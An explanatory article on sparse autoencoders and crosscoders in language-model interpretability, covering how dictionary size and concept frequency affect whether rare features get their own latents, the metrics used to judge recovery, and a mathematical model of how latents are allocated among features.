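# How dictionary size affects the recovery of rare features by sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

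## What are sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, and when has one recovered a feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Each entry is a latent, and the number of entries is the dictionary size, or width. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models at once, which lets researchers look for differences between them. Both tools come from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Some concepts are very common in text and others are very rare, and a dictionary generally has to be large before the rare ones get their own latents. Measuring that effect requires defining which features a dictionary should contain and what counts as recovering one.

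### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the main list has 2,304 entries. Trying to interpret a network one neuron at a time, by looking for what makes each number go up, mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

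Researchers therefore look for directions instead, which are patterns across the whole list of numbers. Their working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept is present to the extent that the activation vector extends along that concept's direction, which is called a feature. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a model uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them.

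*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error caused by the overlap in very small cases. In one, three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If only one is active, with strength 1, reading the activation along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the truth exactly. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the activation is zero, just as it would be if none were active. Superposition therefore works when features are seldom active together. In another case, two features point in opposite directions along a line, and each is active independently with probability *p*. A decoder of the same kind loses a share *p*/(1−*p*) of each feature's variance, which is about 1% when each feature is active 1% of the time and 25% when each is active 20% of the time.

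Researchers have not settled whether networks really consist of features in this sense. Bricken and colleagues thought that finding similar features in different models suggested that they do, but left open the possibility that features are instead a convenient description after the fact.

### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector *x* into one number per latent, the latent's own activation:

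$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned list of weights and $b_i$ a learned offset. Taking the maximum with zero, an operation known as ReLU, switches off every latent whose sum comes out negative. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions $d_i$, each scaled by its activation, on top of a constant vector *c*:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers so that the following loss is small on average over a large body of text:

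$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the latent activations, and λ sets its weight. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this version to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. In the penalty, they multiplied each latent's activation by the length of its direction, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long.

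In a toy example, the activation is *x* = (2, 3.4, 3.7) and the dictionary has four latents with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8), (0, −0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6, 0). Each latent's encoder weights equal its direction, and the offsets and the constant vector are zero. The encoder's four sums are 2, 5, −0.5 and −3.64, so the first two latents fire with activations 2 and 5 and the others stay at zero. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 3, 4), which differs from the original by (0, 0.4, −0.3), a squared error of 0.25. If the first latent stood for French text and the second for mentions of a dog, a researcher could read the token as mostly dog and partly French, with a small unexplained remainder.

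Two latents fired here. The average number that fire per token is called the L0, and it is the usual measure of sparsity. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million to 34 million latents, all with an L0 below 300. The active latents accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations (the explained variance).

### Three ways to keep the code sparse

The original method, the L1 penalty, has two drawbacks. It penalizes the size of an activation and not only its presence, so training shrinks activations below the values that would reconstruct best. In the toy example with λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the second latent's activation is 4.9, although 5 gives a better reconstruction. The penalty also controls L0 only indirectly, so researchers have to try several values of λ to get the sparsity they want.

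In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the L0 at *k* and removes the pressure to shrink activations, but every token gets the same number of latents however much content it has.

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) loosen that last constraint by keeping the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens. With *k* = 32 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, BatchTopK keeps the 131,072 strongest activations, an average of 32 per token. Individual tokens in their experiments used anywhere from one latent to more than 80. After training, they replace this selection with a fixed threshold, so that the result for one token no longer depends on the others in its batch.

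### Latents are guesses at features

None of these training rules checks whether a latent matches one of the model's own features. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, so it is not evidence of how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues point out that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, themselves warn that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. A latent can blend several features or share one with other latents, and some latents may correspond to nothing in the model.

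Some latents are dead, meaning that they do not fire on a large test sample. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used samples of 10 million tokens. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary were alive, so a dictionary's total size can greatly overstate the number of latents that fire. The test can also misclassify latents for rare concepts. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens, at scattered places, has about a 37% chance of not firing in the sample, in which case it would count as dead even if it tracked its concept perfectly.

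### Judging recovery by direction

When researchers know a feature's true direction, they can compare it with the latents' directions. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Nobody knows the true directions inside a real language model, so researchers mostly run this test on synthetic data, where they invent the features and add them up to make artificial activations.

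In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct L0. They compared each feature with its closest latent, using a cosine similarity of 0.8 as the threshold for a match. When some features occurred much more often than others, all four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7 to 9%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions. The experiment leaves out the correlations and hierarchies expected among real concepts, so its percentages should not be applied to language models.

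These percentages also should not be compared directly with those from other studies, because the cut-off for a match differs. A cosine of 0.8 allows an angle of up to about 37 degrees. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) requires 0.90, or about 26 degrees, and *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) requires 0.95, or about 18 degrees. A strict cut-off can hide substantial improvement below it. In one comparison in the latter paper, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Both shares look like failure, but the typical feature's best cosine rose from 0.572 to 0.712.

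The share of features recovered also depends on the sparsity setting. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained SAEs on a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. A TopK SAE with about four active latents recovered all 22 in every run. An L1-trained SAE recovered 77% at a similar sparsity, and 15% when a weaker penalty let nearly 15 latents fire at once. The study rightly excluded the other 10 features, which the toy network had dropped, because no dictionary can recover what the model does not represent.

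Researchers must also choose whether one latent may count for several features. In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 artificial features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) pair latents and features one to one and average the cosines of the pairs. They recommend training dictionaries of 4,096 latents on it, arguing that real dictionaries are always smaller than the number of features in the model. The average therefore covers only 4,096 pairs. At least 12,288 features are left unpaired and do not lower the score, so a dictionary that captured only the most common quarter of the features could score perfectly. For questions about rare features, a count of the features that have a match is more informative.

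### Judging recovery by firing

We can also treat a latent as a detector and test whether it fires when the concept is present. Precision is the share of the latent's firings at which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences at which the latent fires. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. Suppose a concept occurs at 100 of a million tokens, and a latent fires at 80 tokens, including 60 of those 100. Precision is 75%, recall is 60%, and F1 is about 0.67. Accuracy, the share of all tokens classified correctly, would be uninformative here because a latent that never fired would score 99.99%.

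Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute these scores for each latent against the feature its direction matches best. On real models, the experimenter has to supply labels. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled datasets, for properties such as sentiment or the language of a text, and measured how well the single best latent predicted each label. They admit this assumes that the properties people think of are ones the model treats as units. Scores for direction and scores for firing can also disagree. Shi and colleagues cite an audit by Chanin in which the two kinds of score were best at different values of L0, so no single setting was best for both, even on data with known answers.

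### Judging recovery by reading the texts

Most latents in a real model have neither a known direction nor a set of labels to compare them with, so someone has to read the passages on which they fire. Templeton and colleagues looked at the strongest examples and also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations per latent, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the description fits cleanly. For the latents they chose to examine, the descriptions fitted strong activations well and weak ones less well. These grades measure specificity, which is close to precision. They found sensitivity, the counterpart of recall, much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept.

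To decide whether a dictionary had a latent for a given concept, researchers in the same study fed the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described what each latent responded to, and a human rater judged whether the description was mainly about the concept or some part of it. This method would count a suitable latent as missing if it ranked sixth.

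Reading the texts that activate a latent can give a wrong idea of what it represents. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from earlier work that responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation that it responded to every "stop" still earned a high automated score. They expect this kind of error to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding their directions or firing patterns at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated reading, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Shi and colleagues note that the rest of each SAE still learned, so the result does not make latents meaningless. But it does mean that a tidy set of example texts is poor evidence that the model itself uses the latent's direction. To test whether it does, researchers change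 the latent's activation and see how the model's output changes.

### What a missing latent means

A concept without its own latent may still be represented in the model, and even in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a latent for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York state. Their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. The absence of a latent therefore shows little more than that the dictionary has no separate entry for the concept.

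### Three frequencies

A concept can be rare in the model's training text, which affects whether the model learned it at all, or in the dictionary's training text, which sets how many examples the dictionary had to learn from. A concept that appears once per 10 million tokens occurs about 50 times in the 500 million tokens that Korznikov and colleagues used for their SAEs on real models. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on a mixture very similar to Claude's training text, and say they cannot tell which of the two frequencies matters. Their counts are approximate because they searched for each concept's name with a space on either side, so a search for the element lead also counts the verb. Synthetic experiments avoid this ambiguity because they have no language model, and the experimenter sets how often each feature fires.

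The third is the test text, which can change a latent's score even if the latent stays the same. Suppose a latent catches 60% of a concept's occurrences and fires wrongly on one in 100,000 other tokens. Its precision is about 86% on text where the concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens, but about 6% where the concept occurs once in a million.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder to follow features across the layers of one model and to compare different models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken the second use, called model diffing, to the way programmers review only what changed between two versions of a program. In model diffing, both models process the same text. The crosscoder's encoder takes their two activation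 vectors together and computes one activation for each latent. Its decoder has two directions for each latent, one for reconstructing each model's vector. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) uses this design to compare a base model with its chat-tuned version.

A latent thus represents the same thing in both models if it fires on the same text, even when its two directions are very different. If one direction has near-zero length, the latent contributes to only one model, and researchers label it exclusive to that model. This label can be wrong, which is an error a single-model SAE cannot make. When Jiralerspong and Bricken tested crosscoders on artificial concepts, they counted two kinds of false positive among the latents labelled exclusive: those that matched a concept both models had, and those that matched no concept.

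## How rare can a concept be before a dictionary misses it?

In the most direct measurement, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet, looked in each one for latents for several hundred concepts, and compared the results with how often each concept appeared in text. A concept had roughly even odds of having its own latent when it appeared about once in *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of alive latents in the dictionary. The largest dictionary had about 12 million alive latents, so it had roughly even odds of including a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens, or about once in ninety novels of 100,000 words each (at three-quarters of a word per token).

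### How the test worked

All three dictionaries were trained on activations from the model's middle layer, with the same L1 penalty weight. For the frequency study, Templeton and colleagues chose four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and took 100 to 200 concepts from each. They favoured concepts that a single word expresses without much ambiguity, and made sure the words ranged from common to very rare.

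The human rater counted a concept as included if the explanation of at least one of its five strongest latents was mainly about the concept or some part of it. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for "mid-20th century physicists" would not count as a Richard Feynman latent, but one for mid-20th century physicists and especially Feynman would just barely count.

### The threshold in the three dictionaries

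Elements that appeared often in text similar to the dictionaries' training data almost always had a latent, while elements that were rare or absent did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a latent was similar across the four categories, so the pattern is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one category, such as the names of elements.

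In each dictionary, this threshold frequency was slightly lower than one divided by the number of alive latents. The figures in the table are calculated from the approximate shares of dead latents.

| Dictionary | Total latents | Dead | Alive | One over alive latents | Mentions per billion tokens at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million tokens | 970 |
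| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 370 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million tokens | 85 |

The threshold followed the number of alive latents rather than the total number. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the total grew 32-fold, while the number of alive latents grew only about 11-fold. A prediction based on the total would be that the largest dictionary reaches concepts that occur once in 34 million tokens, which are nearly three times rarer than the rarest it could reach.

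Templeton and colleagues also rescaled the results, in effect multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents. A concept that occurs once in 2.7 million tokens has a rescaled frequency of about 0.4 in the smallest dictionary, 1 in the middle one and 4.3 in the largest, so it would probably be missing from the first, have about even odds in the second and probably be present in the third. After rescaling, the three curves nearly coincided in a single S-shape when plotted against the logarithm of frequency. The S-shape means there is no sharp cut-off, and some concepts above the threshold had no latent while some below it did. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the curve is connected to Zipf's law, a regularity in how word frequencies fall off.

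The count of alive latents is least certain for the largest dictionary, because its threshold concepts are so rare that the 10-million-token sample may not contain them. Some of the 65% counted as dead may therefore be working latents for very rare concepts. The miscount is probably smaller than this suggests, because latents often fire on more than a concept's name. For example, many of the Sonnet latents for countries also fire when the text describes the country without naming it.

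### Extrapolating to rarer concepts

Templeton and colleagues infer from this pattern that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with on the order of a billion alive latents, about 85 times as many alive latents as their largest dictionary had. If 65% of the latents were dead, as in that dictionary, the total needed would be nearly 3 billion. The share of dead latents rose with each increase in dictionary size, so the total could be higher, although they expect better training methods to lower that share.

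They also estimate that the training data needed would grow in proportion to the number of features learned. This assumes that a concept must appear some fixed number of times in the data before a dictionary learns a latent for it. A dictionary with ten times as many latents would reach concepts about ten times as rare, so it would need ten times as much text for those concepts to appear equally often. They do not give the fixed number, but if it were 1,000, a concept at the largest dictionary's threshold would require about 12 billion tokens and a once-in-a-billion concept would require a trillion.

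Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so increasing both 85-fold would multiply it by more than 7,000. Templeton and colleagues found that, to lower the training loss with the least compute, the number of latents should grow somewhat faster than the number of steps. A larger dictionary trained this way would get fewer examples of each newly reachable concept. This approach minimizes average loss, to which a very rare concept contributes almost nothing, so it may be a bad way to find rare concepts.

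I would treat the billion-latent figure as a rough guide at best. The three dictionaries span an 11-fold range of alive latents, and the figure is 85 times the top of that range. A billion alive latents would also represent fewer than a billion different concepts, because larger dictionaries use some of their latents for narrower versions of concepts that smaller ones already had. This happened with Sonnet's San Francisco latent, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found the same in other models.

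Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They expect that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives two possible reasons why SAEs miss structure in a model. There may be an extraordinary number of very rare features, or SAEs may rest on wrong assumptions about how models represent things, in which case adding latents would not necessarily help.

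### The London boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of individual streets in many of them, but the procedure found latents in the 34M dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model knew the other 13 or so too, so a gap in its knowledge cannot explain why the procedure found no latents for them.

Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model contains many more features than they found, and that even larger dictionaries might extract them. The first claim seems likely to be right, but the test does not quite establish it. A model can list all 32 boroughs without having a separate feature for each in its middle layer. It could represent some boroughs as combinations of broader features, or retrieve their names mainly in other layers. In either case, the dictionary would have no single direction to find for those boroughs. The 60% figure alone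 also does not show that the gaps are related to frequency. Showing that would require counting how often the text mentions each borough.

### Errors in counting mentions

The search required a space on both sides of each name, so it missed "cadmium" before a comma or a full stop, as well as plurals, names in other languages and passages that describe a thing without naming it. Words with several meanings can inflate the counts, but choosing unambiguous words should have limited that error. The true frequencies are therefore probably higher than the measured ones.

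This affects the exact position of the threshold. If the search found one mention in three, the true threshold for the largest dictionary would be about one mention in 4 million tokens, and a concept that actually occurred once in a billion tokens would need about 3 billion alive latents. The comparison between dictionaries is more reliable, because Templeton and colleagues used the same counts for all three. An error that multiplied every frequency by the same factor would shift all the curves equally, so they would still overlap.

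The error probably varies by concept, though. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what language models know back to their training text, compares plain string search with entity search, which identifies the entity a passage mentions. String search came closest to matching entity search for the most common entities, but entity search still found more correct passages for at least 60% of them. For entities of middling frequency, it found at least 20 additional correct passages in 40% of cases. For the rarest entities, it found only a few more, but these entities have so few passages that the proportional increase is large. If the Sonnet counts have the same bias, they understate rare concepts by a larger factor than common ones, and the true curve is steeper than the measured one.

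### Errors in judging whether a latent exists

The procedure could miss a rare concept's latent even when one exists. Tokenizers usually break rare words into pieces, so the last token of "praseodymium" may be only a fragment of the word, and the strongest latents there may relate more to spelling than to chemistry. Claude 3 Sonnet may also describe a latent for one obscure metal as a latent for rare-earth metals in general, which the rater would have to reject. These problems affect common words less, so part of the fall in the curve could come from the test itself.

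Other errors make recovery look better than it is. The rater accepted latents that matched only part of a concept, and each concept had five chances to be matched. A larger dictionary also has more latents that might match by luck. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that, in SAEs for image models, the score for matching latents to labelled concepts rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, even when the SAEs were untrained.

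Having a person look for an explanation that singles out cadmium is a stricter test than a statistical match, so I doubt that luck accounts for much of the Sonnet result. Still, the procedure included no untrained or randomized dictionary for comparison. Such a comparison would be useful because the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored well on automated interpretability.

### Names of things, in one layer of one model

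It is easy to estimate how often elements, cities, animals and foods occur by counting their names. Many of the more interesting latents in the same dictionaries represent concepts that no single word names. For example, one latent in the 1M dictionary responds to errors in computer code, including misspelled variable names, division by zero and array overflows. A string search can't count how often that concept occurs, so nobody knows whether abstract concepts follow the same curve.

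The curve also relies on a single training run per dictionary size, and rare latents seem the most likely to change between runs. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that SAEs should give consistent results, compares pairs of latents from separate runs on artificial data. The more often the latents in a pair fired, the more similar they were to each other. A second 34M dictionary might therefore include a different set of rare cities, even if it included just as many.

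The three runs may have differed in more than dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues used their analysis of training compute to choose the number of training steps for the 34M dictionary, and a longer run would have included more examples of each rare concept. If the larger dictionaries were trained on more text, the extra examples may explain some of their better coverage.

Finally, Sonnet itself may have had no clear direction for some of the concepts missing from the dictionaries. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so a concept that was rare in that text was probably rare in Sonnet's too. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that how often a term occurred in a model's training text can be predicted, with some accuracy, from how well the model represents it linearly, though the paper makes no claim about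 cause.

### No replication on another model

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the Sonnet test on another model. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers would need a different model, dictionaries of several sizes trained on it, and a way to count how often concepts appear in the training text.

Two recent papers train SAEs of different sizes but use them to study other questions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, including dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smallest model. It tests how well the SAEs reconstruct activations and whether particular latents can make a model refuse requests. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) trains a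 separate SAE for each model, layer and dictionary size and holds the other settings fixed within each model family, as a replication would need to do. It uses the SAEs to study unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model.

A replication with dictionaries of this size would also be limited. If the Sonnet rule held for 65,000 alive latents, the threshold would be one mention in 65,000 tokens, or about 15 per million. Most chemical elements are rarer than that in ordinary text, so the researchers would have to use much more common words and would learn little about the rare end of the curve.

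*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) comes closest to providing a second curve. It plots the share of tokens that have a latent against how often those tokens occur in physics papers. A token counts as having a latent if it is among the ten tokens whose predicted probability that latent's direction raises most. SAEs fine-tuned on text retrieved for its relevance to physics covered many more of the rare tokens than SAEs fine-tuned on general web text. This supports a link between frequency and coverage, but the experiment varied the training text, not the number of latents, so it cannot test the rule about alive latents.

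The evidence from image models is a single suggestive case. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* looked for a latent for purple underparts in a set of bird photographs where very few birds have them. None of the four images retrieved for the best-matching latent showed purple underparts. The paper attributes this to too few training examples, which is plausible, but one failed match cannot establish the cause.

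### Where the rule breaks down on artificial data

Artificial data cannot replicate a result about Claude, but it does show that the Sonnet rule fails in general. In the benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built, even the rarest of the 16,384 features has a base firing rate of about once in 2,000 samples. With the recommended 4,096 latents, the rule would give any feature that fires more often than once in 4,096 samples better than even odds of having its own latent. Every feature is above that threshold, but they cannot all have such odds because there are four features for every latent. The rule can work only if the number of concepts at each frequency is suitable, as it apparently was for the words in the Sonnet test.

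For the same benchmark, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) instead assumes that a dictionary of 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. This is at least possible for any distribution of frequencies, but the paper uses it as a working assumption to build other tests and does not check it.

Experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 features and as many latents, allow a rough check of the Sonnet rule. In one version, every feature fired on 0.625% of samples, 20 times the frequency the rule would require. Recovery still depended heavily on the SAE's design, with TopK recovering 99.9% of the features and BatchTopK recovering 3 of the 3,200.

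In the other version, frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to about 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 54% of the features were more common than 1 in 3,200, so the rule would predict latents for roughly that share. The TopK SAE had latents for 43%, which is fairly close, but the other three designs had them for only 7 to 9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. If each SAE recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the cut-off would be about 1 in 1,100 samples for TopK and between 1 in 30 and 1 in 40 for the others. Of those others, the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, departed slightly from that order, missing some of the most common features and finding a few more of middling frequency.

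These experiments packed 32 random directions into each dimension and required a close match in direction, so we can learn little about language models from the exact cut-offs. The roughly 30-fold gap in cut-offs between designs with the same number of latents is more worrying for applying the Sonnet threshold elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which was not among the four designs tested, and nobody has measured how far a different sparsity rule would move the threshold on a real language model.

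## Why do dictionaries learn common features before rare ones?

Training an SAE means lowering its average loss over many tokens, and a latent for a rare feature lowers the loss on only a few of them. If two features are equally strong, but one is present on 1% of tokens and the other on 0.001%, a latent for the first lowers the average loss a thousand times as much. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath use this idea in a mathematical model of how a dictionary divides its latents among features. The model predicts that the dictionary learns common features first, and it shows how a handful of them could take up most of a large dictionary.

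### The allocation model

Suppose a dictionary has $N$ latents and gives $n_i$ of them to feature $i$, which is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average loss on that feature when it is present, counting both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. The best dictionary minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Splitting the loss into a separate term for each feature requires two main assumptions. First, each latent fires only when one particular feature is present, and its direction lies within the part of the activation space that the feature occupies. Second, different features occupy parts of the space at right angles to each other, so their squared errors add. An error of 0.3 on one feature and 0.4 on another then gives a total of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If both errors pointed the same way, the total would be (0.3 + 0.4)²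 = 0.49, and the loss would not split into one term per feature.

Neither assumption holds exactly in real networks, because features in superposition overlap and some latents blend several features. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this and make the assumptions for convenience. They also assume that training always finds the best allocation, which tests on artificial data give reason to doubt.

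### Features that are either on or off

In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present with strength 1. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the squared error whenever it appears. One latent reconstructs the feature perfectly, leaving only the sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1. A second latent for the same feature would not lower the loss further. The first latent for feature $i$ therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature appears. With $N$ latents, the loss is lowest when each of the $N$ most frequent features has one.

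For example, if λ = 0.1 and three features appear on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of tokens, latents for them would reduce the loss by 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009. A dictionary with two latents should leave out the third feature, and one with three should include it without changing the other two.

To find how fast the loss falls, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies follow a power law, with the feature of rank $i$ appearing in proportion to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ for some positive α. The loss that a larger dictionary could still remove is proportional to the combined frequency of the missing features:

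$$\sum_{i>N} i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \int_N^\infty i^{-(1+\alpha)}\,di = \frac{N^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

So this part of the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Making the dictionary a hundred times larger cuts this part to a hundredth if α = 1, but only to a tenth if α = 0.5, because more of the total frequency then lies with rare features. The loss of real SAEs also falls roughly as a power of dictionary size, which fits this account, although continuous features can produce a power law too.

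A feature's strength matters as well as its frequency. A missing feature of strength *s* adds $s^2$ to the loss each time it appears, so latents should go to the features with the largest $p_i s_i^2$. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) illustrates this with artificial data in which some features fire on 2% of samples with a typical strength of 1, and others fire on 20% with a typical strength of 0.2. The product $p_i s_i^2$ is 0.02 for the rare, strong features and 0.008 for the common, weak ones, so under the allocation model the dictionary should learn the rare features first.

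The ordering by frequency does not depend on features being at exact right angles. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derive a similar ordering without that assumption in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

### Features that vary continuously

Many concepts come in degrees or positions, which a single on-off direction does not describe well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, represents ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. In each case the activations traced a smooth curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold. When they gradually shifted an activation from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

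An SAE can cover a manifold with a few latents that fire together in varying proportions, or it can tile the manifold by dividing it into small regions and giving each region its own latent. An L1 penalty can make tiling worthwhile even when a few latents are enough to reconstruct every point.

Four latents that point right, up, left and down can represent a feature whose values lie on a circle of radius 1. A point at the far right needs one latent with activation 1. A point halfway between right and up needs two latents with activations of 0.71 each, so its penalty is 41% higher. With eight evenly spaced latents, the highest penalty on the circle is 8% above the minimum, and with 24 it is 0.9% above.

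These reductions in loss are small, but they can still exceed the reduction from learning a rare feature. Suppose the circle is present on 10% of tokens and λ is 0.1. If reconstruction is exact throughout, going from eight latents to 24 lowers the average loss by about 0.0005, or 0.00003 for each of the 16 extra latents. A latent for a new on-off feature of strength 1 lowers it by 0.9 times the feature's frequency. The 16 latents therefore reduce the loss more when used for the circle, unless the new features appear more often than about once in 29,000 tokens.

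Michaud and colleagues saw this kind of tiling when they trained small L1 SAEs on points from a circle. Each latent fired on one arc, the arcs narrowed as the dictionary grew, and the loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents.

### How tiling slows the discovery of rare features

For a general result, the allocation model assumes that every feature is a manifold on which the loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. A small β means that extra latents keep helping a little for a very long time. At the best allocation, one more latent must save the same amount wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a latent would lower the loss. The saving on feature $i$ is proportional to $p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, and setting this equal for all features gives

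$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

The model then stops allocating latents at the rank where a feature's share falls to about one latent, so rarer features get none. *D* is the number of features that get latents.

If β is less than α, then γ is greater than 1, and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ approaches a fixed limit however many features it includes. The most common features therefore keep a fixed percentage of the dictionary as it grows. Feature $i$ gets a number of latents proportional to $N i^{-\gamma}$, which reaches one at a rank proportional to $N^{1/\gamma}$. This gives

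$$D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

Since the exponent is less than 1, the number of features found grows more slowly than the number of latents. The loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$, mostly because the dictionary keeps refining features it already has.

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the sum keeps growing as it includes more features. Common features then take up a shrinking share of the dictionary, $D$ grows in proportion to $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, just as it does for on-off features.

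With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, γ is 4/3 and *D* grows as $N^{3/4}$. A dictionary a hundred times larger finds about 32 times as many features, so the average number of latents per feature roughly triples. The rarest feature it finds is 1,000 times rarer than the rarest one the smaller dictionary finds. If all the features were on-off, it would be 10,000 times rarer. In a very large dictionary, the most common feature takes about 28% of the latents and the second most common takes about 11%.

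In general, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ or $N^{-(1+\beta)}$, whichever is slower. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the measured threshold fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of alive latents. That would fit if either α or β were close to zero, so we cannot tell from this measurement whether Sonnet's dictionaries were tiling.

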